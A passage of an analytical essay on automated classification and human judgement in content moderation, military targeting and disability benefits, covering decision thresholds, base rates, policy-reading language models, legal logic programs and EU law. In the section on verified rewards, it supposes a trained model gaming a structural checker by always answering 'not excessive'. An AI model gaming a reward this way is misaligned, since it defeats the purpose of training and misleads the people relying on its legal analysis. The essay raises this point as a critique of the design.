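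A project can record disagreement among annotators or try to remove it with better instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. They divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 tweets.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
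|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators. Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions, so the detail in the guidelines seems to have produced the agreement. Detailed guidelines for a bad rule might have produced just as much. Still, users can read a written rule and object to it, but they can't do that if the rule exists only as a pattern in crowdworkers' votes. A platform enforcing a published policy has good reason to prefer the prescriptive approach, while a researcher studying what different groups find hateful should prefer the descriptive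 one.

Legal labels don't fit either approach neatly, because a court has to reach one result but does so after hearing arguments for different ones. Korre and colleagues preserved the disagreement among their three legally trained judges by turning the votes into a scale. A tweet that one of the three would prosecute was labelled "unlikely prosecutable", and a tweet with two votes was labelled "likely prosecutable". Each label is a count of three people's opinions, though its name sounds like a forecast of what a prosecutor would do. The scale still preserves more information than discarding disputed cases would. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) warns that discarding them can make the task look simpler than it is.

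### From costs to a threshold

Even with perfect labels, a system will be unsure about some new cases, and somebody has to decide how sure is sure enough. Decision theory gives a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a post is illegal. If a platform removes the post, it makes a false positive error with probability 1 − p. If it leaves the post up, it makes a false negative error with probability p. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the error gives the expected cost of each choice. Removal has the lower expected cost when

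(1 − p) × cost of a false positive < p × cost of a false negative

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If removing a legal post is as bad as missing an illegal one, the platform should remove a post when the probability that it is illegal is above 50 per cent. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 per cent. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If he meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Scholars have analysed standards of proof in this way since the late 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

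The formula doesn't determine how harmful each error is. A false positive in targeting may kill a civilian and his family, while a false negative spares a fighter who might kill several people next week or never fight again. In benefits, the harm depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. A false positive from a system that identifies disabled people gives public money to someone who does not qualify, but a false positive from a fraud detector may leave a disabled person without an income. An agency that used the same threshold for both systems would protect the wrong party in one of them.

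The rule also assumes that the institution must act now or not at all. Suppose an officer's threshold is 80 per cent and she is 85 per cent sure that a man is a fighter. If another hour of surveillance would probably settle the question and he poses no immediate danger, she should wait.

### When the category is rare

Suppose a system searches 1,000,000 people for members of a category that includes 2 per cent of them. The system has 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

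| | In the category | Not in the category |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Flagged | 18,000 | 9,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 970,200 |

The system flags 27,800 people, of whom 18,000 belong to the category, so its precision is about 65 per cent. If only 0.2 per cent of people belonged to the category, the same system would correctly flag 1,800 people and wrongly flag 9,980, and its precision would fall to about 15 per cent.

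A flag is strong evidence in both cases because it is 90 times as common among members as among other people. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal tests can be written as a minimum value for this ratio. But if someone was very unlikely to be a member before the flag, strong evidence can still leave considerable doubt. With a threshold of 80 per cent, a flag alone would not justify action in either population.

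A score that looks like a probability can also mislead when the category is rare. A score is calibrated when, for example, 80 per cent of the cases that receive 0.8 belong to the category. Suppose a model is calibrated on data in which half the posts are hateful, and a platform uses it where only 2 per cent are. In the calibration data, a score of 0.8 means the evidence favours "hateful" by four to one. On the platform, evidence of the same strength raises the probability from 2 per cent to only about 7.5 per cent.

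Researchers often create this kind of imbalance on purpose, because annotators would otherwise spend most of their time on harmless posts. The screening model that Bazaid and Zubiaga used flagged 16.8 per cent of the comments they had collected as sexist, but flagged comments made up 41.9 per cent of those they sent to annotators. A platform can correct for this by labelling a random sample of its own posts. An army can't easily do the same, because it doesn't know how many fighters are hiding in a population and can't find out by asking them.

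### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The treaty does not say how much doubt is enough. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the legal scholars Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts report that Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. This resembles the cost formula, and the same evidence could therefore permit an attack on a man who seems about to fire a rocket but not on one who is asleep.

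The United States used to deny that customary law required commanders to presume that a person is protected. Its 2015 manual warned that enemies could exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position, and commanders must now presume protection unless the information available at the time indicates that the person is a lawful target. A footnote adds that this does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that commanders could still make timely decisions in good faith.

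Nasu and Watts think the new wording goes further than the treaty, which protects people only in cases of doubt. The American version seems to tell soldiers to start by treating everyone as a civilian. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published by Articles of War, a lawyer who has advised on targets objects that some doubt almost always exists, and that the manual does not state how certain a commander must be to overcome the presumption. The objection is stronger for software, because an engineer who wants a system to flag targets has to pick a cut-off, whereas a commander can form an honest judgement without putting a number on it. The word "indicates" could fit a cut-off of 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

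After a strike, the Department of War uses a different test. It accepts that it harmed civilians only if this is "more likely than not". Suppose the evidence gives a 40 per cent chance that a man was a civilian. That much doubt seems like it should protect him before the attack, but afterwards it would probably keep his death out of the civilian count. Engineers who used the count as ground truth would then treat the strike as a success.

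In benefit claims, how much doubt is allowed depends on the programme and the stage. A claimant for US Social Security generally has to prove on the balance of the evidence that she is disabled, though at the last step the agency must show that other work exists. If the evidence is evenly balanced on a point she has to prove, she loses. In American veterans' benefits, an approximate balance favours the veteran. To stop Social Security payments on medical grounds, the agency usually needs substantial evidence that the person's condition has improved. A calibrated score of 0.5 could therefore support a refusal, an award or continued payment, depending on which decision the official is making.

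Speech raises doubts about meaning as well as fact. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set aside several convictions for insulting soldiers with the slogan "soldiers are murderers". It held that when a statement has more than one reasonable meaning, a court may not convict on the punishable one without first giving sound reasons for rejecting the others. A classifier that picks the most likely reading gives no such reasons. If it assigns the punishable meaning a probability of 70 per cent, it will flag the post at any threshold below that, while a German court would still have to explain why it ruled out the lawful meaning.

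A platform may reasonably delete a post with less certainty than a criminal court needs to convict, because the deletion does not send anyone to prison. But a platform may delete millions of posts, so even a small error rate can silence more people than all of a country's prosecutors do.

### Why a score is not a standard of proof

In many countries, a civil court finds for a claimant if her case is more likely true than not. Each of the 27,800 people flagged in the population of a million has about a 65 per cent chance of belonging to the category. If that probability were enough, a court could find against all of them without hearing other evidence, even though 9,800 of them do not belong. Most people think this would be wrong, although it would produce more correct results than finding for all of them.

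Philosophers call this the proof paradox, and Ross (2024) discusses it in asking whether legal proof is simply a matter of probability. Many writers conclude that it is not, because a court needs evidence about the particular person. Lee-Stronach (2023) disagrees in *Just Probabilities*, arguing that standards of proof are thresholds of probability, but that working out the relevant probability requires more than statistics. He draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that good evidence is causally connected to the fact in dispute. When a witness testifies to seeing a man fire a rocket, his firing it caused her testimony, whereas he might change phones as often as known fighters do without ever having fired anything.

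The two sides may not disagree much about classifiers. Neither would let an official treat a score built from other people's habits as proof about a particular person. Lee-Stronach's view would allow a system whose evidence has the right causal connection, though, such as one that tracks a rocket back to the person who launched it.

A standard of proof also comes with rules about who must prove what, which evidence counts and how the other side can reply, and a score alone does not determine any of these.

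Judges and juries rarely put a number on their doubts, and nobody knows how often they are right when they say they are sure. Researchers can at least check a classifier's score against new cases and count its errors. An official can therefore use a well-tested score as one piece of evidence, provided she knows which population it came from and who made the labels.

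## Whether models that read the rule itself remove the problem

The housing association's problems came from defining "unreasonable noise" as 60 decibels for ten minutes. Suppose it instead gives a language model the tenancy agreement, the recordings and the tenants' written statements, and asks whether the noise was unreasonable. The model could classify a tenant's shouting because of a fire as reasonable, even though nobody had listed fires as an exception, and a 45-decibel hum that keeps people awake as unreasonable. If the board decides that musicians may practise until midnight, it can add a sentence to the policy the same evening.

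A model that reads the rule itself needs no fixed list of features. This is a good reply to the argument that a label's content is fixed before the case arrives, but it works only if the model's verdicts follow the rule's text. Even then, tenants may be owed something besides a correct verdict.

### From a written policy to a verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that take a developer's policy and a piece of content and produce reasoning and a verdict. A platform can change the rule just by editing the policy. It would have to retrain a conventional classifier, which learns from labelled posts and never receives the policy.

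Human labels still play a part, because OpenAI trained the internal tool behind these models by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' verdicts. A model trained this way might repeat the experts' mistakes under any policy it is given. Thresholds can remain too. The system in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability that a post breaks the supplied policy, then applies a cut-off. The paper's sample prompt also has space for the account's biography, country, follower count and recent posts, which give the model some of the facts about speaker and audience that a text-only classifier lacks.

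OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a reasoning model that reads the policy, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. For some subjects it uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the reasoning model will examine, so the reasoning model never sees anything they miss.

In one of OpenAI's tests, models received several policies at once and had to give the right label under all of them. The larger of the two new models succeeded on 46.3 per cent of items and GPT-5 on 43.2 per cent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The measure is strict, but it is relevant to an institution that applies several rules to each case.

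### Whether verdicts follow the definition

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions mention a target, for example, but only some mention exceptions or possible consequences. The researchers combined the elements into new definitions and gave these to three small open models.

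The effects of adding a definition differed by model. Flan-T5 scored higher with any definition than with none. Llama 3 did best on one set of test sentences without a definition, with a macro-F1 of 85 per cent, compared with at most 80 per cent when given one. The researchers suspect that those sentences were in its training data. For Mistral, an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions cut errors on harmless posts that look hateful from 35 to 23 per cent, but the model then missed more disguised hatred, which the exception was not meant to affect. Melis and colleagues did not test the element that refers to laws.

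Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology tested legal wording. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026) gave two small models seven definitions of hate speech and 3,728 test sentences. One definition followed the Croatian Criminal Code, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred.

| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3: harmless posts flagged | Llama 3: hateful posts missed | Qwen 2.5: harmless posts flagged | Qwen 2.5: hateful posts missed |
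|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43% | 3% | 31% | 5% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 32% | 6% | 28% | 3% |
| Based on Croatian law | 47% | 2% | 21% | 18% |

Llama's overall accuracy hides these shifts, because it stayed between 84 and 86 per cent under all seven definitions. The Croatian text made Qwen much more lenient and Llama slightly more severe, so the two models cannot both have been following it well. Qwen may have followed it better. Dragomir scored every definition against the same labels, and in one test sentence labelled hateful, the speaker says she cares more about the dirt under her shoe than about women. That is contemptuous but hard to call incitement. Some of Qwen's "misses" could therefore be correct applications of a narrow law.

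Both models' errors were concentrated in posts that need context. Llama correctly cleared only 3 per cent of posts that quoted hatred in order to reject it when given the basic definition, and 34 per cent when given Reddit's wording. It would probably have failed to clear the couple's repost of a threat with details of their vigil under either wording.

*The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026) found that laws and platform policies generally steered two models better than definitions built from an academic framework. This may be because the models' training data includes many laws and platform rules. If so, the models may partly be recalling a familiar policy, which would not help an institution with an unusual one.

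Newer models do better, though not consistently. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models up to 3,014 words of policy. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 caught 67 per cent of the violations, and 55 per cent of the posts it flagged were violations. GPT-5.6 caught 58 per cent of the violations, and 31 per cent of the posts it flagged were violations. Bluesky's own system flagged nothing wrongly but caught only 12 per cent of the violations. Only 2.7 per cent of the random posts broke the rules, so the two models' recall differs by only two or three posts, but the gap in precision is more substantial.

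More detailed policy text roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and brought the models' verdicts closer to the human labels. Majumdar and colleagues also report that 95 to 96 per cent of verdicts stayed the same however much of the policy a model received. That figure can hide large changes among flagged posts, because most posts were never in doubt. If a model flagged 8 per cent of posts under a short policy and only half of those under a long one, 96 per cent of its verdicts would stay the same even though half of the people it had accused would be cleared.

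A model can also be poor at following the policy in its prompt. Meta trained Llama Guard, a safety model, on its own fixed list of harms. When the researchers gave Llama Guard Bluesky's policy, it reached an F1 score of 0.24 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model that Meta built it from.

None of these studies tests whether editing one clause changes the right verdicts, as it must if rules are to be easy to revise. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on a small classifier. The edit changed the correct answer in 30 cases, and one of the classifier's two outputs was right both before and after the edit in 21 of them. Majumdar and colleagues leave the question open for larger models.

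### Rewording and reasons

A board that edits its policy wants the edit's meaning, not its phrasing, to affect verdicts. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter verdicts on the same content. It proposes keeping the model fixed and changing the policy by relabelling past cases. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites similar evidence about models that judges might ask for the ordinary meaning of a legal term. If two phrasings that any lawyer would treat alike give different results, the outcome depends on a difference in wording that nobody chose as a basis for the decision.

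A model's reasons could reveal such problems if they describe what produced its verdict. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that a model can give coherent reasons that fit the policy while giving weight to quite different cues. The evidence it cites dates from 2023, so the argument may overstate the problem in current models. An institution could check by changing something the reasons don't mention, for example by rewriting a tenant's statement in clumsy English. If the verdict changed, that would show the stated reasons were incomplete.

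Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of the policy behind their verdicts. One model never cited half of the 177 rules. When two models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. This shows that citations vary with verdicts, but the same pattern would appear if a model settled on its verdict first and then chose rules to support it. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, and they rarely agreed beyond chance (kappa of 0.27). Some of these disputes may have no right answer that a better model could find.

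An institution might at least use a model to find the words that will cause disputes. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, tried this on the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. Measured against the answers of 12 annotators, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 0.84 and Llama 2 scored 0.67. Both models are now old, so current models can probably do better. But the annotators agreed little among themselves, as the law students in Maastricht had at first, which makes scores based on their answers less reliable. A lawyer could use a model's list of doubtful words as a first draft, then ask a second model what the first had missed.

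### Turning law into logic

Once people know which words in a law are doubtful, they can try to write the rest as a program whose results anyone can check. Catala, a programming language for statutes, expresses each provision as a general rule with exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces the general one. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception applies, it reports a gap. *Closing the Loop* notes that work in Catala exposed an error in the official software that calculates French family benefits. A fixed scoring system would have returned a number in every case and hidden the problem.

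Language models can draft such programs. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) used ChatGPT-5 to turn Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data, into if-then rules and then into PROLEG code. PROLEG is a logic language, first developed for Japanese civil law, that keeps track of exceptions and the burden of proof. In the test case, a bank kept using a customer's data after he withdrew his consent, and the finished program correctly found this unlawful.

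Lawyers reviewing the draft found gaps. ChatGPT had included the rules that people must give consent freely and be able to withdraw it, but left out the rule that a request for consent must be in clear language and distinct from other matters. A bank that buried its request on page 40 of its terms could pass a check built on that draft. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) reports a worse result with the much older GPT-4. Three of GPT-4's four translations ran without errors but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those put the duty on the wrong people.

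A program can allow for more than one meaning of a vague term. Under Italian law, a thief who uses force only on a handbag commits snatch theft, but if the force reaches the owner, the crime is robbery. Which crime it is can depend on how closely the bag was attached to the owner's body, which nobody can measure objectively. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a choice rule, which lists several possible degrees of attachment and makes the program work out a separate outcome for each. If a photograph shows a space between the bag and the owner's waist, a lawyer can add that fact and rule out some of those degrees.

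The judge then sees that the case could go either way, and why. By contrast, Gur-Arieh and colleagues complain that language models often force a borderline case into a "yes" or "no", so users never learn it was borderline. Choice rules show a doubt only if the programmers expected it and listed the possible degrees in advance.

### An excessive force claim in a proof checker

*Closing the Loop* proposes combining the two methods. A language model would write a legal argument in a formal language, and a small separate program, the checker, would accept or reject it. The idea comes from mathematics, where models write proofs and a proof checker tests every step.

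*Graham v. Connor* (1989) is one example. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out, which a police officer found suspicious. Officers stopped and handcuffed him, and he was left with a broken foot. The US Supreme Court held that force is excessive if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. It told courts to consider the seriousness of the suspected crime, any immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape.

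| Step | Who or what answers it | What the checker can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officers seize Graham? | A person or model, from the evidence | The argument contains a finding |
| How serious was the suspected crime? | A person or model | There is an answer with a reason |
| Was he an immediate threat? | A person or model | There is an answer with a reason |
| Did he resist or try to escape? | A person or model | There is an answer with a reason |
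| Was the force excessive? | A person or model | The answer comes after all three factors |
| Did the officers violate his rights? | The checker | The conclusion follows from the findings |

This would catch a lawyer or a model that failed to consider resistance, or that found the force excessive and then concluded that the officers had done nothing wrong. But if someone changes "excessive" to "not excessive" and leaves every other entry alone, the checker will accept that argument too, because it has to take the answer as given. The Court's three factors were also not a complete list, so a program that requires only those three would treat an argument as complete even if it never mentioned that Graham was ill.

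The formal version of the law can also be wrong, a problem *Closing the Loop* calls the specification gap. Its own main example concerns Congress's power over interstate commerce. The proposed program treats any federal law regulating non-economic activity as beyond that power, whatever the other factors. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity, so the checker would consistently enforce a disputed reading.

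*Closing the Loop* explains how precedent narrows open texture by drawing on the philosopher John Horty, who treats each precedent as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. Danger now outranks recreation, so the next court must treat a fast motor scooter the same way, and a program could check whether it did. An ambulance raises a reason no court has ranked, so the judge can still decide either way.

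Courts can also overturn precedent. A US appeals court once considered it settled by earlier decisions that a harbour dredge was not a "vessel", but the Supreme Court held in 2005 that it was. The reversal deserves more attention than the footnote it gets in *Closing the Loop*, because a checker loaded with the earlier decisions would have certified the wrong answer.

### What a verified reward teaches

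The same checker could help train models. A model would write several formal translations of one provision, which would be tested against legal commentary and worked examples. A translation would get full marks if it was well formed and passed every test, partial credit if it was well formed but failed some, and nothing otherwise. Training would make the model more likely to produce translations like those that scored above the group's average.

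This scheme is attractive for filing deadlines because the right date follows from the rule and the calendar, so a model cannot earn reward by sounding persuasive. *Closing the Loop* describes the reward as impossible to game in the relevant sense, since the checker never rewards what it cannot certify.

The checks on structure for "excessive" would reward filling in every box and drawing the conclusion that follows, so a model that always wrote "not excessive" could score as well as a careful one. The trainers could prevent this by adding past cases with known answers, but that would be training on labels again, with the same weaknesses, and the model would learn to agree with whoever decided those cases. *Closing the Loop* is a proposal without benchmark results, so nobody yet knows how well even the simpler part would work.

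### Which losses remain

The housing association would benefit most clearly in handling exceptions. A model that can infer why people shout in a burning building does not need the rule to include an exception for fires. The small models in the hate speech studies often failed even when the prompt spelled out an exception, but current models are much more capable, and a fire is an easy case.

Models also preserve more of the facts that a form has no field for. A tenant can describe the wake in her own words, and a benefits claimant like Dana can submit her diary. But somebody still has to supply the facts. A model analyzing drone video could have the whole Red Cross guidance in its prompt and still be unable to determine whether the crates on a truck held shells or food. Linna and Linna (2025) warn in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a system that decides on weak evidence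 without applying the burden of proof bypasses a basic part of a fair procedure.

A model that reads the rule preserves only part of the concept's openness. The policy can keep the word "unreasonable", and the hum from the computers can count as unreasonable. But the model learned how people use the word from past writing, so it may be slow to reflect a change in what neighbours expect. The association could correct it by adding detail to the policy, and the Bluesky results suggest that detail makes verdicts more accurate. With enough detail, however, the board returns to a fixed limit such as 60 decibels after 11 p.m. *CoPE* (2025) observes that platforms already write exacting standards for frontline reviewers, who are mostly not allowed to use discretion. A model may therefore preserve nearly as much of the concept's openness as those reviewers do.

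The loss of authority may get worse, because the old software at least had a figure that the board could find and debate, while the boundary of "unreasonable" now lies somewhere in a model that another company trained. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's developer can also set instructions that take priority over the association's policy. Agreement between models would not settle who should decide. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study in which models applying the same written principles disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what counts as "humanity's benefit", but they would find unanimity more worrying, since it would make a choice among reasonable readings look like a fact.

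The violinist would be somewhat better off, because she could read the model's reasons and reply, and the model might change its verdict. But the association could also reword its question and get the first verdict again, and neither verdict would bind it next month. Neumann and colleagues argue that models should only assist people with such decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for them. A formal check could show her that the case against her rests on one judgement, that an hour's practice is unreasonable. She would still need someone at the association to hear her argument on that point, with the power to accept it.

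## Which judgements should be reserved for people

Answering the violinist's argument is one of at least five judgements that an institution could keep for people when it adopts a classifier.

| Judgement | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operational definition | Whether "functional capacity" means what an applicant can do without her wheelchair | The whole system |
| Setting the threshold | How high a score puts a man on a target list | The whole system |
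| Recognising an exception | Letting an ambulance into the park | A single case |
| Weighing values in a hard case | Whether a newspaper may quote a threat in a headline, which informs readers but also spreads the threat | A single case |
| Answering to the affected person | Telling the violinist why an hour's practice is unreasonable, and changing the decision if she is right | A single case |

Officials choose a definition and a threshold once for everybody, so they can spend months on them and consult anyone they like. A shortage of staff is therefore a poor reason to leave either choice to a supplier's engineer. The other three judgements arise case by case, so the work they require grows with the number of cases.

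Which people make the judgement also matters. According to the officers who described Lavender, people set its cut-off but lowered it when targets ran short. A finance department could set a disability threshold just as badly by choosing it to fit a budget.

### Better judgement

People give at least four reasons for reserving a decision for a person. The most familiar is that people judge better.

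1. Some cases depend on facts or values that the definition and the data leave out.
2. People notice and weigh these better than classifiers do.
3. An institution should give each decision to whoever makes it best.
4. So people should decide those cases.

The main objection is that the second premise may stop being true, since a language model can already recognise exceptions that a decibel meter misses. *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas* (Krištofík, 2024) recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, was once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered, "Nothing." If he was right, the third premise will eventually count in favour of the model. B., the Israeli officer who trusted statistics more than a grieving soldier, already reasoned this way.

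In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that some tasks will resist automation however good the models become. More data can supply missing information but cannot settle a disagreement about what the same information means. Li's example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old whose family disagree about how aggressive it should be. The doctor learns what the patient wants partly by talking to her, and the conversation changes what she wants, so nobody could have written down her wishes beforehand.

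This is a good argument against a questionnaire, but a weaker one against a model that can hold the conversation itself. Li adds that a machine can only simulate sincerity. That gives the patient a reason to distrust the machine, but it does not show that the machine would choose the wrong treatment.

### Authority

1. Where the law leaves a matter open, applying it can mean choosing between values.
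2. When the state uses its power over someone, only a person whom the law has authorised may make that choice.
3. A classifier has no such authority.
4. So an authorised person must make the choice.

Krištofík defends a version of this argument. He thinks lawmakers use indeterminate language to require a value judgement, so the limit on automation would remain even if a program could process vague words perfectly. He would automate areas of law without such language.

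That test seems too coarse for whole areas of law. The law students in Maastricht found open-textured terms in most clauses of some legal texts. Such terms also have clear cases, such as a Social Security claimant who earns a salary of $10,000 a month.

The main objection is to the third premise, because a legislature can grant the authority by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. The argument then holds only in a narrower form. The model's decisions would be lawful, but neither the legislature nor the official who adopts the model would have chosen how the model applies the word "unreasonable".

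The argument is also weak when a platform enforces its own rules, since Meta doesn't need a statute to decide what it will publish.

### Dignity

1. Anyone who decides to kill, punish or refuse help to a person ought to consider what the decision means for that person.
2. Only a being that understands what death or hardship is to someone can consider this.
3. A classifier has no such understanding.
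4. So leaving the decision to a classifier wrongs the person, even if the result is correct.

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) similarly argue that the legal framework depends on moments of "morally engaged human decision-making", and that systems which generate targets treat people en masse as objects to be processed.

One objection is that people often decide without such engagement. A gunner who shells a map reference does not think about each soldier there, and the law allows him to fire. Defenders can answer that a person at least *might* stop to think. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could lawfully have shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but he did not because the man was visibly "a fellow-creature". But in the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German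 soldier taking a bath, disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired.

The argument for reserving judgements for people is most persuasive for killing and fairly weak for routine administration. A soldier may spare someone whom the army may lawfully kill, and that chance of mercy is worth something to the person targeted. It matters much less when a platform deletes an advertisement, and some benefit claimants would rather describe incontinence to a computer than to a stranger.

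### Answerability

1. When an institution seriously harms someone, some person must be able to explain the decision, put it right where possible and take the blame if it was wrong.
2. A classifier cannot take blame.
3. A person can fairly take blame only for a decision that she could understand and change.
4. So a person who can understand and change the decision must make it.

Li argues that in professional work, the law or a profession may still require a named person to answer for the result, even when a computer can easily do the task. For example, a diagnosis signed by a physician is a different social act from the same diagnosis produced by an algorithm.

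However, the conclusion goes further than the premises support. A commander can be held responsible for choosing a weapon, and a minister for adopting a formula, without deciding each case. Requiring an official to sign off on every result may make things worse if a junior official then takes the blame for a formula she cannot change. The premises do support reserving the choice of definition and threshold for people, and giving someone the power to correct individual results. They support requiring a human decision before each action only where correction would come too late.

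The argument that people judge better than machines is the only one that must weaken as models improve. Even a perfectly accurate model would have no authority unless someone gave it some, and the people it harmed would still need someone who was accountable to them. The argument from dignity would fail if a machine came to understand what death means to a person, but accuracy scores don't measure that understanding.

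### What the differences between the fields change

| | Targeting | Content moderation | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tens of thousands of names in one war | Millions of removals a day on Meta's platforms in late 2024 | Hundreds of thousands of people in one scheme |
| Reversibility | None after a death | The platform can restore a post, but perhaps after the debate has ended | The agency can pay arrears, but cannot supply last month's missed care |
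| Notice | Usually none | Usually a message | A letter, sometimes without the calculation |
| Appeal | None for the dead | To the platform, and sometimes to an outside body | Internal review, then a tribunal or court |
| Adversaries | Fighters who hide among civilians | Users who disguise their wording | Few, though some claimants exaggerate |
| Who bears a wrongful action | The person attacked, relatives and neighbours | The speaker and the audience | The claimant, and often an unpaid carer |
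| Who bears a wrongful failure to act | Soldiers and civilians whom a fighter later attacks | The people whom the post attacks | Taxpayers, if the agency fails to refuse an invalid claim |

In targeting, a person has to recognise exceptions and weigh hard cases before the strike, because there will be no appeal afterwards. Li cites work in economics on the value of waiting before an irreversible choice, and thinks systems built to optimise cannot take it into account. That seems too strong, because an engineer could include the value of waiting in the calculation. But the engineer would need to know how much another hour of watching a particular man might reveal, and what he might do in that hour.

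The person attacked can rarely ask for reasons, so the reasons have to be given to someone else, such as the independent investigators Israel's Supreme Court required in 2006. An enemy who learns which features a targeting system relies on can avoid them or cause civilians to display them, so people need to keep reconsidering the label's definition during a war.

Moderation is different because of its volume. If a moderator needed ten minutes to check a post's speaker, audience and context, reviewing a million removals would take about 21,000 moderators an eight-hour day. Since a platform can restore a post, it can reasonably let software act first on most posts and have people set the rules and the threshold and decide appeals. A post about tomorrow's demonstration is a better candidate for human judgement before removal, because restoring it next week would be useless.

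Benefits agencies have fewer cases, and most claimants want to help. Software can approve clear claims, because a mistaken approval costs the public some money and the claimant nothing at first. A person should decide refusals and cuts that depend on an open question, such as how Dana's unpredictable absences affect her ability to work. Whoever hears an appeal needs the power to change the benefit amount.

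### What European law requires

European law already reserves some of these judgements for people. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which most disability claims involve.

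An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan applicant after SCHUFA gave her a score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because the lender that owed her one did not understand the score, and SCHUFA, which did, had no duty to explain it. The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to show that it decides for itself.

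The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. The agency using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. The Act does not require a person to decide every claim, so an agency could comply by giving a trained supervisor the power to intervene.

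Content moderation is not on the Act's high-risk list. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires all but small platforms to let users complain about a removal. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them by automated means alone. The law thus requires human judgement after a removal, when there are fewer cases to decide and a mistake can still be corrected.

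### New Zealand's welfare law

New Zealand has moved towards automating more benefit decisions. Its Parliament introduced and passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act in a single day, 28 May 2026, without public submissions, and the change took effect on 1 July. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) explains that the ministry could previously automate only a few simple tasks, but can now automate almost any benefit decision.

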